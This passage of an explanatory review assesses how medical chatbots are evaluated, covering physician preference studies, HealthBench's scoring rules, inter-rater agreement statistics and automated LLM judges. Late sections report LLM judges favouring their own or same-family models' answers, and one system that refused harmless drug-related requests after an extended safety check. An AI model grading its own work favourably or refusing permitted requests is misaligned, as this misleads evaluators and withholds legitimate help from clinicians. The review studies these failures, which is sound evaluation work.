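A third result adds to the suspicion that the source of the questions matters. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) covers 1,315 comparisons in which physicians put a question to the company's own chatbot, DoxGPT, and to another tool of their choice. Physicians rated DoxGPT's answer best in 61% of them and OpenEvidence's in 26%, but these percentages are not comparable because DoxGPT was in every comparison and OpenEvidence was only in some. The physicians also knew which tool was which, and Doximity paid them. In 67% of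 cases they called the better answer "nearly the same" or only a "bit better". Across the three results, OpenEvidence won on questions from its own users, general-purpose models won on questions from a hospital's ChatGPT, and DoxGPT won in Doximity's test.

### Preference and factual accuracy

Physicians comparing two answers for accuracy judge which one looks more accurate after a short reading. In Real-POCQi the median comparison took 127 seconds, enough to read about 530 words at a normal speed. The physician had to read both answers and make five judgments in that time, which left little opportunity to look anything up. On MedArena the median was 55 seconds. A specialist can spot many errors that quickly, such as a wrong first-line drug or a misread image, but an omission or a recently revised dose is much easier to miss.

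The source quality ratings in Real-POCQi suggest that physicians' general impressions of an answer influenced their ratings of its specific qualities. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, even though physicians could not see the citations in the main analysis. Some answers named a guideline in the text, which gave physicians some basis for judging the sources. But many may have rated sources higher for the answer they already preferred.

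Showing the citations also seems to have affected the accuracy ratings. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 24.7 points among physicians who saw only text and 35.7 among those who also saw citations, although the facts in the answers were the same. The two groups were made up of different physicians and the confidence intervals overlap, so the increase could be due to chance. But an effect of citations would fit other findings. According to *SciArena* (2025), users of another comparison website preferred answers with more citations even when the citations did not support the claims. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one.

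Accuracy influences people's choices, but so do formatting and length. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly votes on Chatbot Arena, a comparison website open to everyone, rewarded different traits. Structured formatting scored 0.17, wordiness 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Experts may be more careful than the general public. Researchers who voted on SciArena preferred citations that supported the text, and answer length influenced them about half as much as it influenced voters on Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people comparing answers to research questions penalized citations that didn't match the reference list. But it also found that length had a large effect on their choices, while differences in content had no significant effect.

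Even if physicians were perfectly informed, their preferences would not give an error rate. If OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 recommended the same wrong dose, a physician who noticed would mark a tie, just as for two correct answers. A win also counts the same whether the losing answer lacked a useful detail or could have killed the patient. The 30-point lead over GPT-5.5 could therefore occur if both systems were right nearly all the time or if both made serious mistakes.

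A blinded preference is therefore good evidence of which answer specialists find more convincing, but weaker evidence of which is factually correct. Wu and colleagues also warn that clinicians may prefer a wrong answer if it is persuasive. Specialists with time to consult the literature could test this directly with Real-POCQi's public data by checking each pair of answers for errors and counting how often the physicians preferred the one with fewer.

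## Scoring rules written by physicians: HealthBench

Physicians who score or compare chatbots' answers have to repeat the work for every new model. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built HealthBench to avoid this. They had physicians write down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain, so that a program could grade any model's answers. OpenAI released the test in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria had practiced in 60 countries between them. Other groups can run the test, for instance with Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the testing framework Inspect.

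### From a conversation to a score

A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on ideas from physicians, according to Warner and colleagues. Others came from people trying to make a model fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The researchers kept conversations that seemed relevant, realistic and consistent, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for things a good reply should do and negative for things it should avoid.

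An invented example shows how the scoring works. A parent writes that her eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. A fever at that age can be the first sign of a serious infection, and ibuprofen is unsuitable for such a young baby. A physician might write three criteria:

- **+10:** tells the parent to have the baby examined urgently.
- **+5:** asks whether the baby is feeding normally.
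- **−8:** gives a dose of ibuprofen.

The model writes the next reply in the conversation. The automated judge, GPT-4.1, then marks each criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit. The score is:

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

The highest possible total here is 10 + 5 = 15, because the negative criterion doesn't count toward it.

| The model's reply | Points | Score |
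|---|---|---|
| Urges an examination and asks about feeding | 10 + 5 = 15 | 100% |
| Only urges an examination | 10 | 67% |
| Urges an examination, asks about feeding and gives a dose | 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 | 47% |
| Asks about feeding and gives a dose | 5 − 8 = −3 | −20% |

The model's overall score is the average of its scores on all conversations. A single conversation can score below zero and lower the average, but the program reports a negative average as zero.

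The third reply gets almost half the points even though the parent might give the baby the drug, because this formula lets good advice offset dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each case, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of them. That rule penalizes incomplete replies, but a thorough reply with one dangerous sentence could still pass. Preventing that would require some criteria that set the whole score to zero.

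The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the reply follows instructions, so a score of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of the replies are correct. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) notes that some criteria reward avoiding technical jargon. A model can therefore lose points without stating anything false.

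### Hard questions and agreed criteria

HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of 2025 scored below 32%. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians had validated. They concern critical behaviors such as recognizing an emergency and sending the patient for care. OpenAI published these scores for its own models in 2025:

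| Model | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o's score of exactly zero on the hard questions probably means that its average was negative.

The models differ by 35 points on the full test but by only seven on Consensus. Much of the spread on the full test therefore comes from criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation and that other physicians checked less. The models still improved on Consensus, where the share of points they missed fell from 11.3% to 4.3%.

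An average score can also hide unreliable answers. OpenAI looked at both a model's typical reply to a question and its worst. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case. At that rate, a model that averages 60% would score about 40% on its worst replies.

### Physicians' answers in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions, and the same judge graded their replies. Some physicians worked unaided, while others could edit replies that models had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the unaided physicians scored lowest in the September 2024 round, and those who edited the models' replies improved them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than unaided physicians, and physicians' edits no longer raised the models' scores.

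The doctors' unaided scores are weak evidence about their medical skill. Doctors don't usually write chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a list of about ten criteria favors replies that cover many points. The Kenyan doctors who wrote 100-word answers similarly lost marks for omissions.

The editing result is more informative because those physicians started with a full reply and could change anything they considered wrong. If their changes stopped helping, the newer replies may have had few faults that a physician would notice. Alternatively, the physicians may have corrected faults that no criterion covered, which the score could not reflect.

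In OpenAI's later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians, rather than an automated judge applying criteria, then reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities including accuracy and completeness. It also found that the model missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context and ignored local healthcare conditions less often than the physicians did. OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew which replies came from physicians.

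### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on tasks that clinicians bring to them, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of the chatbot for verified clinicians in the United States. The tasks cover consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had held with models. At least three physicians worked on each task.

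OpenAI deliberately included hard cases in the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses. The test also contains 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as a representative sample would.

This choice lowers every model's score compared with everyday use. Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary conversations and 40% on hard ones. If 20% of its everyday conversations were hard, it would average 72%. On a test where 70% were hard, it would average 52%.

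OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the tasks with unlimited time and access to the web. The results were:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 means that their answers earned, on average, less than half of the points that other physicians had set for them. It doesn't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. Some of the lost points must reflect errors, but others must reflect short answers and differences of opinion about what an answer should include.

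The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians is less certain. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that their system's score on the same 525 tasks has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 points either way. If the other scores are about as uncertain, GPT-5.4's lead could easily be due to chance, and Gemini and the physicians are level.

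Some of ChatGPT for Clinicians' advantage over plain GPT-5.4 probably comes from its clinical search function. Three independent doctors named the correct sources for 355 of the examples, and the tool cited those sources more often than the physicians did. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain is due to the clinical set-up and how much to the way OpenAI built the test.

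OpenAI reports a much higher figure for everyday use. Before the launch, doctors tried the tool on 6,924 conversations in their clinical work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. This doesn't contradict the 59.0, which is the share of available points earned on mostly hard tasks, where answers lose points for leaving things out. The 99.6% includes every answer in which the doctor saw nothing unsafe or inaccurate, so it depends on how many errors the doctors caught.

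### Settings that change the score

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model could raise its score by writing more. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length to discourage this, and *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the test in a larger suite, reports the adjusted score. The formula in Cruz and Rey-Blanco's paper does not adjust for length. Their system scored 62.7 against 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but the two scores are not on the same scale if OpenAI's figure of 59.0 includes the adjustment.

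Another reason to doubt the 62.7 score is that Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, the company that makes the system, and improved it over many versions while measuring it on the same 525 tasks. They added specialist modules for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology because those subjects had the most points left to gain. The system would probably score lower on new questions.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's experiments are more useful as evidence about the test. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the clinician sends a follow-up message. In one, the clinician asks what the FODMAP diet is (it restricts certain carbohydrates), then asks for a table of permitted foods. OpenAI's standard program for running such tests gives the model only the last message, so the model has to produce a table without knowing which diet the clinician means. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system the whole conversation,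 its score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with one automated judge and from 52.2 to 58.5 with another.

Changing the judge and changing the program therefore each moved the score by more than the 3.7 points separating their system from OpenAI's. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that its judge was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the 34 shared across conversations. The paper compares models only under the same judge and doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

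Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that the criteria penalize excessive caution. Their system checks whether a drug is dangerous for the patient and can refuse a request such as writing a leaflet that recommends it. When they extended the check to every kind of task, the system refused harmless requests that only mentioned a drug, and its score on a sample of 50 tasks fell by 13.8 points.

OpenAI also misconfigured a HealthBench evaluation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 with the wrong scores, and OpenAI published corrected ones on September 22. Readers had only the wrong scores for almost three weeks. A hospital that compares chatbots by HealthBench scores would do better to run the benchmark on all of them itself, with the same judge and settings.

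### The developer of a tested model

OpenAI wrote both tests and uses them to rank its own models against competitors' models. OpenAI says a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries has reviewed over 700,000 model responses. Their feedback becomes scoring criteria and informs how ChatGPT answers health questions. If the same physicians influence both ChatGPT and the tests, ChatGPT could gain points by learning their preferences without becoming more accurate.

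OpenAI replies that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations, including Stanford's MedHELM and Medmarks, and that HealthBench's questions and criteria are public. The outside rankings are only partly convincing because Medmarks includes HealthBench. Publishing the criteria is a stronger defense because critics can check them, but any developer can also tune a system to them.

The scores do not suggest that HealthBench strongly favors OpenAI's own models. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1.1 points of the plain GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional. If doctors found the hard cases by testing OpenAI's models, the selection should have put those models at a disadvantage. OpenEvidence's results on HealthBench questions give more reason to doubt the scoring. It ranked first when physicians compared answers but scored well behind other systems under the written criteria, though OpenEvidence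 helped to run the physician comparisons.

### Personal opinion and clinical guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench should base its criteria on strong clinical evidence instead of expert opinion, which can reflect one doctor's habits or one region's practice. They see the greatest risk in low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines there may differ and the test has few questions about neglected tropical diseases. For instance, a physician in Europe might give points for advice to watch a child's fever at home for two days, while a physician in a region with malaria would want an immediate blood test.

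The points are also a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people assign them without a clear reason for ranking one item above another. In the example of the baby with a fever, if a physician had given the ibuprofen criterion −3 instead of −8, the third reply would have scored 80% instead of 47%. OpenEvidence made the same kind of objection when it complained about the missing email header.

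The 34 shared criteria are a partial safeguard, since several physicians had to validate them. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians still disagree in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer meets them.

Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to advice with better evidence. The links would show which criteria need revision when a guideline changes. Their plan also includes the exceptions needed for local conditions. *GAPS* goes further and has a program generate the criteria from guidelines. Neither approach would help much with patients the guidelines don't cover, for whom the doctors in Lee and colleagues' study turned to case reports.

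Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, come closest to testing Mutisya and colleagues' objection. They examined 985 of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional and traced 881 of them to guidelines, which is 89%, although the paper gives 86%. They found 28 criteria that contradicted guidelines, which could affect at most 28 of the 525 tasks, or about 5%. The result suggests that physicians' opinions mostly follow guidelines, at least when several physicians work on each example. It may not hold for the original HealthBench, whose criteria were checked less. It also doesn't answer the concern about regions, because a criterion can match an American guideline and conflict with a Kenyan one.

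Kaul and Khurshid regard the close match with guidelines as a limitation. Guidelines are human summaries of the evidence and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on real patients' outcomes after treatment, so that models could eventually help write guidelines. Such data would be harder to use than a list of criteria, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, as in the study of bypass patients who were already taking statins. But a model that correctly departed from a guideline would lose points under criteria that follow it.

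## How far physicians agree, and whether a model can grade for them

All the results so far rest on physicians' judgments, whether the physicians scored answers, chose between them or wrote the criteria. Many studies therefore report how much their raters agreed, but these figures are easy to misread.

### Near-perfect agreement with a low kappa

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, put 22 patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery to five chatbots. Two vascular surgeons scored the 110 answers on several scales. One scale was for risk to the patient, from 0 (no sign of risk) to 2 (high risk). The surgeons gave the same risk score to 98.2% of the answers, yet kappa was only 0.491. The paper does not print the full table of scores, but this one reproduces both figures:

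| | Second surgeon sees no risk | Second surgeon sees some risk |
|---|---|---|
| First surgeon sees no risk | 107 | 1 |
| First surgeon sees some risk | 1 | 1 |

Each surgeon saw no risk in 108 of the 110 answers, or 98.2%. If both had scored at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.982² + 0.018², or 96.4%, of the answers. Kappa is then:

kappa = (0.982 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.49

Chance left only 3.6 percentage points for the surgeons to gain, and they gained about half of them.

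Kappa depends heavily here on the single answer that both surgeons considered risky. In each row below, the surgeons agree on 108 of 110 answers and split the other two, one each way:

| Both see no risk | Both see some risk | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0 | 98.2% | −0.01 |
| 107 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.49 |
| 98 | 10 | 98.2% | 0.90 |

The 95% confidence interval for the published kappa runs from just below 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues estimated it from 2,000 random samples of 110 answers, with repeats allowed. More than a third of such samples miss the one answer that both surgeons flagged, and kappa then drops to about zero. About one in twelve includes that answer but neither of the two on which the surgeons disagreed, which gives a kappa of 1. We therefore can't tell from this study whether surgeons recognize the same answers as risky, because the chatbots gave almost no risky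 answers. Testing that would require many more bad answers.

The same two surgeons agreed well on scales with more varied scores. For overall quality, scored from 1 to 5, they gave the same score to 93.6% of answers, and kappa was 0.829. For visible details such as authors and sources, scored from 0 to 4, they did so for 89.1%, and kappa was 0.898. The higher a scale's percentage agreement, the lower its kappa.

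Some researchers add a measure that doesn't fall when one label dominates. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports an adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.96 for the surgeons, but also for all three rows above, including the one in which they never flagged the same answer. The adjusted figure is useful only beside the ordinary kappa, and the full table of scores is more useful than either.

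### The reliability of an average

At the other extreme, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy. Three oral surgeons scored 900 chatbot answers about mouth cancer from 1 to 5 against a German guideline. The ICC measures the reliability of their average score, not one surgeon's.

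Averaging the scores of k raters who make independent errors divides the variance of those errors by k, which raises the ICC:

ICC of the average = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation from raters and chance / k)

An ICC of 0.959 for the average of three surgeons' scores implies about 0.89 for a single surgeon, which is still very high. The gap is larger when agreement is lower. The average of the three surgeons' clarity scores had an ICC of 0.737, which implies about 0.48 for one surgeon. Vollmer and colleagues describe the clarity result as good, but they call anything below 0.50 poor. A hospital that planned to have one surgeon score each answer should expect a reliability of about 0.48 for clarity.

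Several features of the study made high agreement on accuracy likely. Some chatbots could consult the guideline and others couldn't, so the answers varied a lot in quality. The surgeons saw the reference answer beside each reply, and they had practiced grading ten answers together.

High agreement also doesn't show that scores are fair, because raters who share an expectation can all be too generous. In a second round, Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from the answers and asked the surgeons to guess which ones came from a model with the guideline. They guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. One chatbot with the guideline had a mean accuracy score of 4.78 in that round, compared with 3.80 in the first. The ICC was 0.965, but the researchers suspect that the surgeons' expectations raised the chatbot's score.

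### Disputes over HealthBench criteria

HealthBench provides the most evidence on how physicians disagree about chatbots' answers. To check the automated judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met the 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas re-analyzed these decisions in February 2026. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply checked against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

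The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. They actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. This is well below the surgeons' 0.49, although the surgeons' figure is far less certain.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the judgments by source:

| Source of the variation | Share |
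|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row shows that some physicians are stricter than others, but not by much. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The second row shows that replies meet some criteria more often than others. The criterion has much less effect on whether physicians disagree, accounting for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, so rewriting the most disputed criteria would probably not remove most disputes.

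The 81.8% includes both disagreement among physicians and real differences between replies, since one reply may tell a patient to go to the hospital and another may not. The two can be roughly separated. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance among physicians on the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement on the same case accounts for about 60% of it, and hardly any of that disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter overall. The rest of the 81.8%, about 20 percentage points, probably reflects differences between the replies.

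Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of the disagreement. They found no two medical specialties with clearly different dispute rates. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty disagreed as often as others, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern concerned the conversations themselves. For some of them, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the conversation involved uncertainty, and of what kind:

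| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only in the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds are the disputed cases divided by the undisputed ones, or 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 for the first row and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 for the last. The share of disputed cases roughly doubles between those rows, a slightly smaller increase than the 2.55-fold rise in the odds.

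Physicians agree as often when the medical evidence is unsettled as when it is settled, possibly because the criterion is often whether the reply admits the uncertainty, which they can see on the page. Missing information leaves more to judgment. If a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before a tooth extraction but doesn't name the drug, one physician may accept general advice to call the dentist, while another may insist that the chatbot ask which drug it is.

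The dispute rates for different kinds of criteria fit this explanation. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. But conversations with missing information may also be graded on different criteria, so the odds ratio could partly reflect that difference.

Better-written conversations would remove only some of the disputes. The three categories in the table explain 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and physicians still disagreed in about one case in eight when the conversation had no uncertainty.

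### The limits of two raters

In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physician raters. When the two disagree, their ratings don't show whether one made a mistake or the profession is divided. Agreement between two physicians is also weak evidence of consensus, because two chosen at random would agree half the time even if the profession were evenly split on whether a reply meets a criterion.

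Very different situations could produce the same 22.5%:

- On every case, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other.
- On 45% of cases, physicians are evenly divided, and on the rest they are unanimous.

In the first situation, a few more raters per case would nearly always reveal the standard view. In the second, almost half of the cases have no standard view, so it makes little sense to score a chatbot against either answer. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

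No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data can't show whether physicians who disagreed held firm views or might have changed their minds a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would be random.

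Philipp and colleagues had more raters per answer, but their questions were simpler. Five models filled in the missing part of sentences from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, judged all the models' answers to 200 of the questions. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. The same physicians agreed much less on how hard the questions were, scoring 0.208 on a measure interpreted much like kappa.

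### Agreement on real clinical questions

Agreement was lower in Real-POCQi, where specialists compared pairs of answers to questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues report that physicians who saw the same pair agreed between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the dimension. But they counted ratings within one step of each other on the five-step scale as agreement, so "A is somewhat better" and "about equal" counted as agreeing.

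Much of that agreement would occur by chance. Two physicians rating at random would be within one step of each other 69% of the time if they chose "about equal" 40% of the time, a mild preference 44% and a strong one 16%, with preferences split evenly between A and B. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and was 0.09 for which answer is easier to verify. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, but by the usual rules of thumb, 0.21 to 0.40 is only fair.

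Low agreement between physicians doesn't invalidate OpenEvidence's lead in that study, because random differences between them cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. It does make one physician's choice poor evidence of which of two answers is better. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that most physicians share, such as one for longer answers.

### Where automated judges match physicians

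Researchers who use an automated judge often do little to check that it grades as a physician would. Of the 49 studies using such judges in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 involved no human experts in checking them, and another 21 involved only one to four. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, found that judges often agreed well with experts where anyone had checked, but that agreement varied greatly between tasks.

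One of the best results comes from the Mayo Clinic. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and the clinic's chatbot, which answers questions about preparing for an operation and recovering from it. Two physicians independently put each exchange into one of four categories, and they discussed any on which they differed:

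- The question was within the chatbot's remit, and the answer was right.
- The question was within its remit, and the answer was wrong, incomplete or missing.
- The question was outside its remit, and the chatbot properly declined or redirected it.
- The question was outside its remit, and the chatbot answered anyway.

The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Collaco and colleagues also combined the categories into acceptable and unacceptable responses:

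| | Physicians: acceptable | Physicians: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 50 | 322 |

This table shows how useful the judge would be to a hospital. If physicians read only the 372 responses that the judge rejected (29% of the total), they would see 90% of the unacceptable ones and miss 35.

The judge's instructions led it through the same decisions the physicians made, with worked examples, and it received approved clinical guidance with each exchange. The team had refined the instructions beforehand on 132 made-up questions. The judge and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they might share blind spots. That can't have been a large problem, since the judge still caught nine in ten of the unacceptable responses, but it may explain some of the 35 it missed.

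The HealthBench result is favorable but more limited. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. When two physicians split on a case, any verdict can match only one of them. Because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of their individual judgments. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good as one more physician on a task where physicians often differ.

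On the German flashcards, model judges agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine model judges, had a kappa of 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians. Combining the votes of five models gave essentially the same result as using Gemini 3 Flash alone. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of automated judges came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

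Some favorable figures are hard to interpret because they lack a kappa. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. That would correspond to a kappa of about 0.74 if replies met 90% of the items, but about 0.51 if they met 95%.

### Omissions

Automated judges do much worse at noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges on 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked the omissions in each answer and how harmful they could be, and by that standard 34% of the answers were incomplete.

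The researchers measured the judges' performance by AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers, no fewer than if they picked answers at random. At the Mayo Clinic, reading 29% of responses was enough to catch 90% of the unacceptable ones.

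The highest AUC on a second set of answers, from HealthBench, was 0.66. That set is a weaker test because GPT-4.1 labeled the answers as complete or incomplete by checking them against physicians' criteria.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. Comparing only their verdicts would count all of these cases as agreement. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer did not tell a pregnant woman to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge cited missing warning signs and conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

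The judges included two older open models and GPT-5 Mini, a small model, so a stronger model might do better. But giving the judges examples and more detailed scoring scales didn't help. The judges flagged more answers as incomplete but were no better at identifying which answers were actually incomplete.

### Rankings and self-preference

Feng and colleagues had three of the models in Real-POCQi do the physicians' task, judging the same pairs of answers without being told which systems wrote them. These models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other three systems differently and expressed stronger preferences than the physicians did.

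The researchers measured the match between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. The averages over the five dimensions were:

| Judge | Average tau against physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
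| A jury of models | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five dimensions. A judge that also ranks it first orders at least three of the six pairs of systems as physicians did, so its tau can't be below zero. GPT-5.5 and the jury each have a negative tau on at least one dimension, so they must have ranked another system first there. They therefore don't fully agree with physicians even about which system is best.

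Physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost level on accuracy, so a model judge that reversed those two made no clear mistake. But physicians placed GPT-5.5 last on every dimension. As a judge, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than physicians did, particularly for accuracy and clinical utility, even though the answers carried no names.

Philipp and colleagues saw the same tendency on the flashcards. Four of five models accepted their own answers more often than models from other families accepted those same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth accepted its own answers less often, by about 4 points. A developer that grades its model with a judge from the same family could therefore raise the model's score by several points.

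This tendency can change a conclusion about safety. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether four models noticed that something was missing. A good reply would ask for the missing details or qualify its advice. After adjusting for each judge's overall leniency, Afrasyab found that judges favored models from their own company. Excluding GPT-5.5's votes on its own replies changed which model seemed to jump to conclusions least often.

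The judges were also more lenient than one of the two independent clinicians who checked a sample of 50 replies. They approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while this clinician approved 52%. The other clinician approved 70%, which is within the judges' range, so the size of the gap depends on the clinician. The test was also imperfect because most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, and some of the shortened messages asked for help rewriting text, where there was little to be cautious about.

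### Why the results differ

Most of the favorable studies gave the judge something to check an answer against. At the Mayo Clinic it had approved guidance and four defined categories, and on the flashcards it had a short reference answer. The tasks were even narrower in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), where GPT-5.1 had to, for example, find a diagnosis in a list or tell whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. One clinician checked the results and found at least 95% of the judge's positive findings correct.

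A judge that looks for omissions has to decide what a good answer should have contained and which gaps are dangerous for this patient. These are clinical judgments that no reference text settles. In DeLucia and colleagues' HealthBench data, judges' AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when they received the physicians' list of what an answer should contain. The researchers rightly did not treat this result as evidence about clinicians, because GPT-4.1 had used the same lists to label the answers. But it does suggest that models agree closely on whether a listed item is present, and that writing the list is the hard part.

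Comparisons between studies can't prove this, since the models, instructions and raters also differ. A study of answers to eye questions, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, is better evidence because the same judge and the same doctors rated several qualities of the same answers. These are the kappas:

| Pair of raters | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and senior eye specialist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
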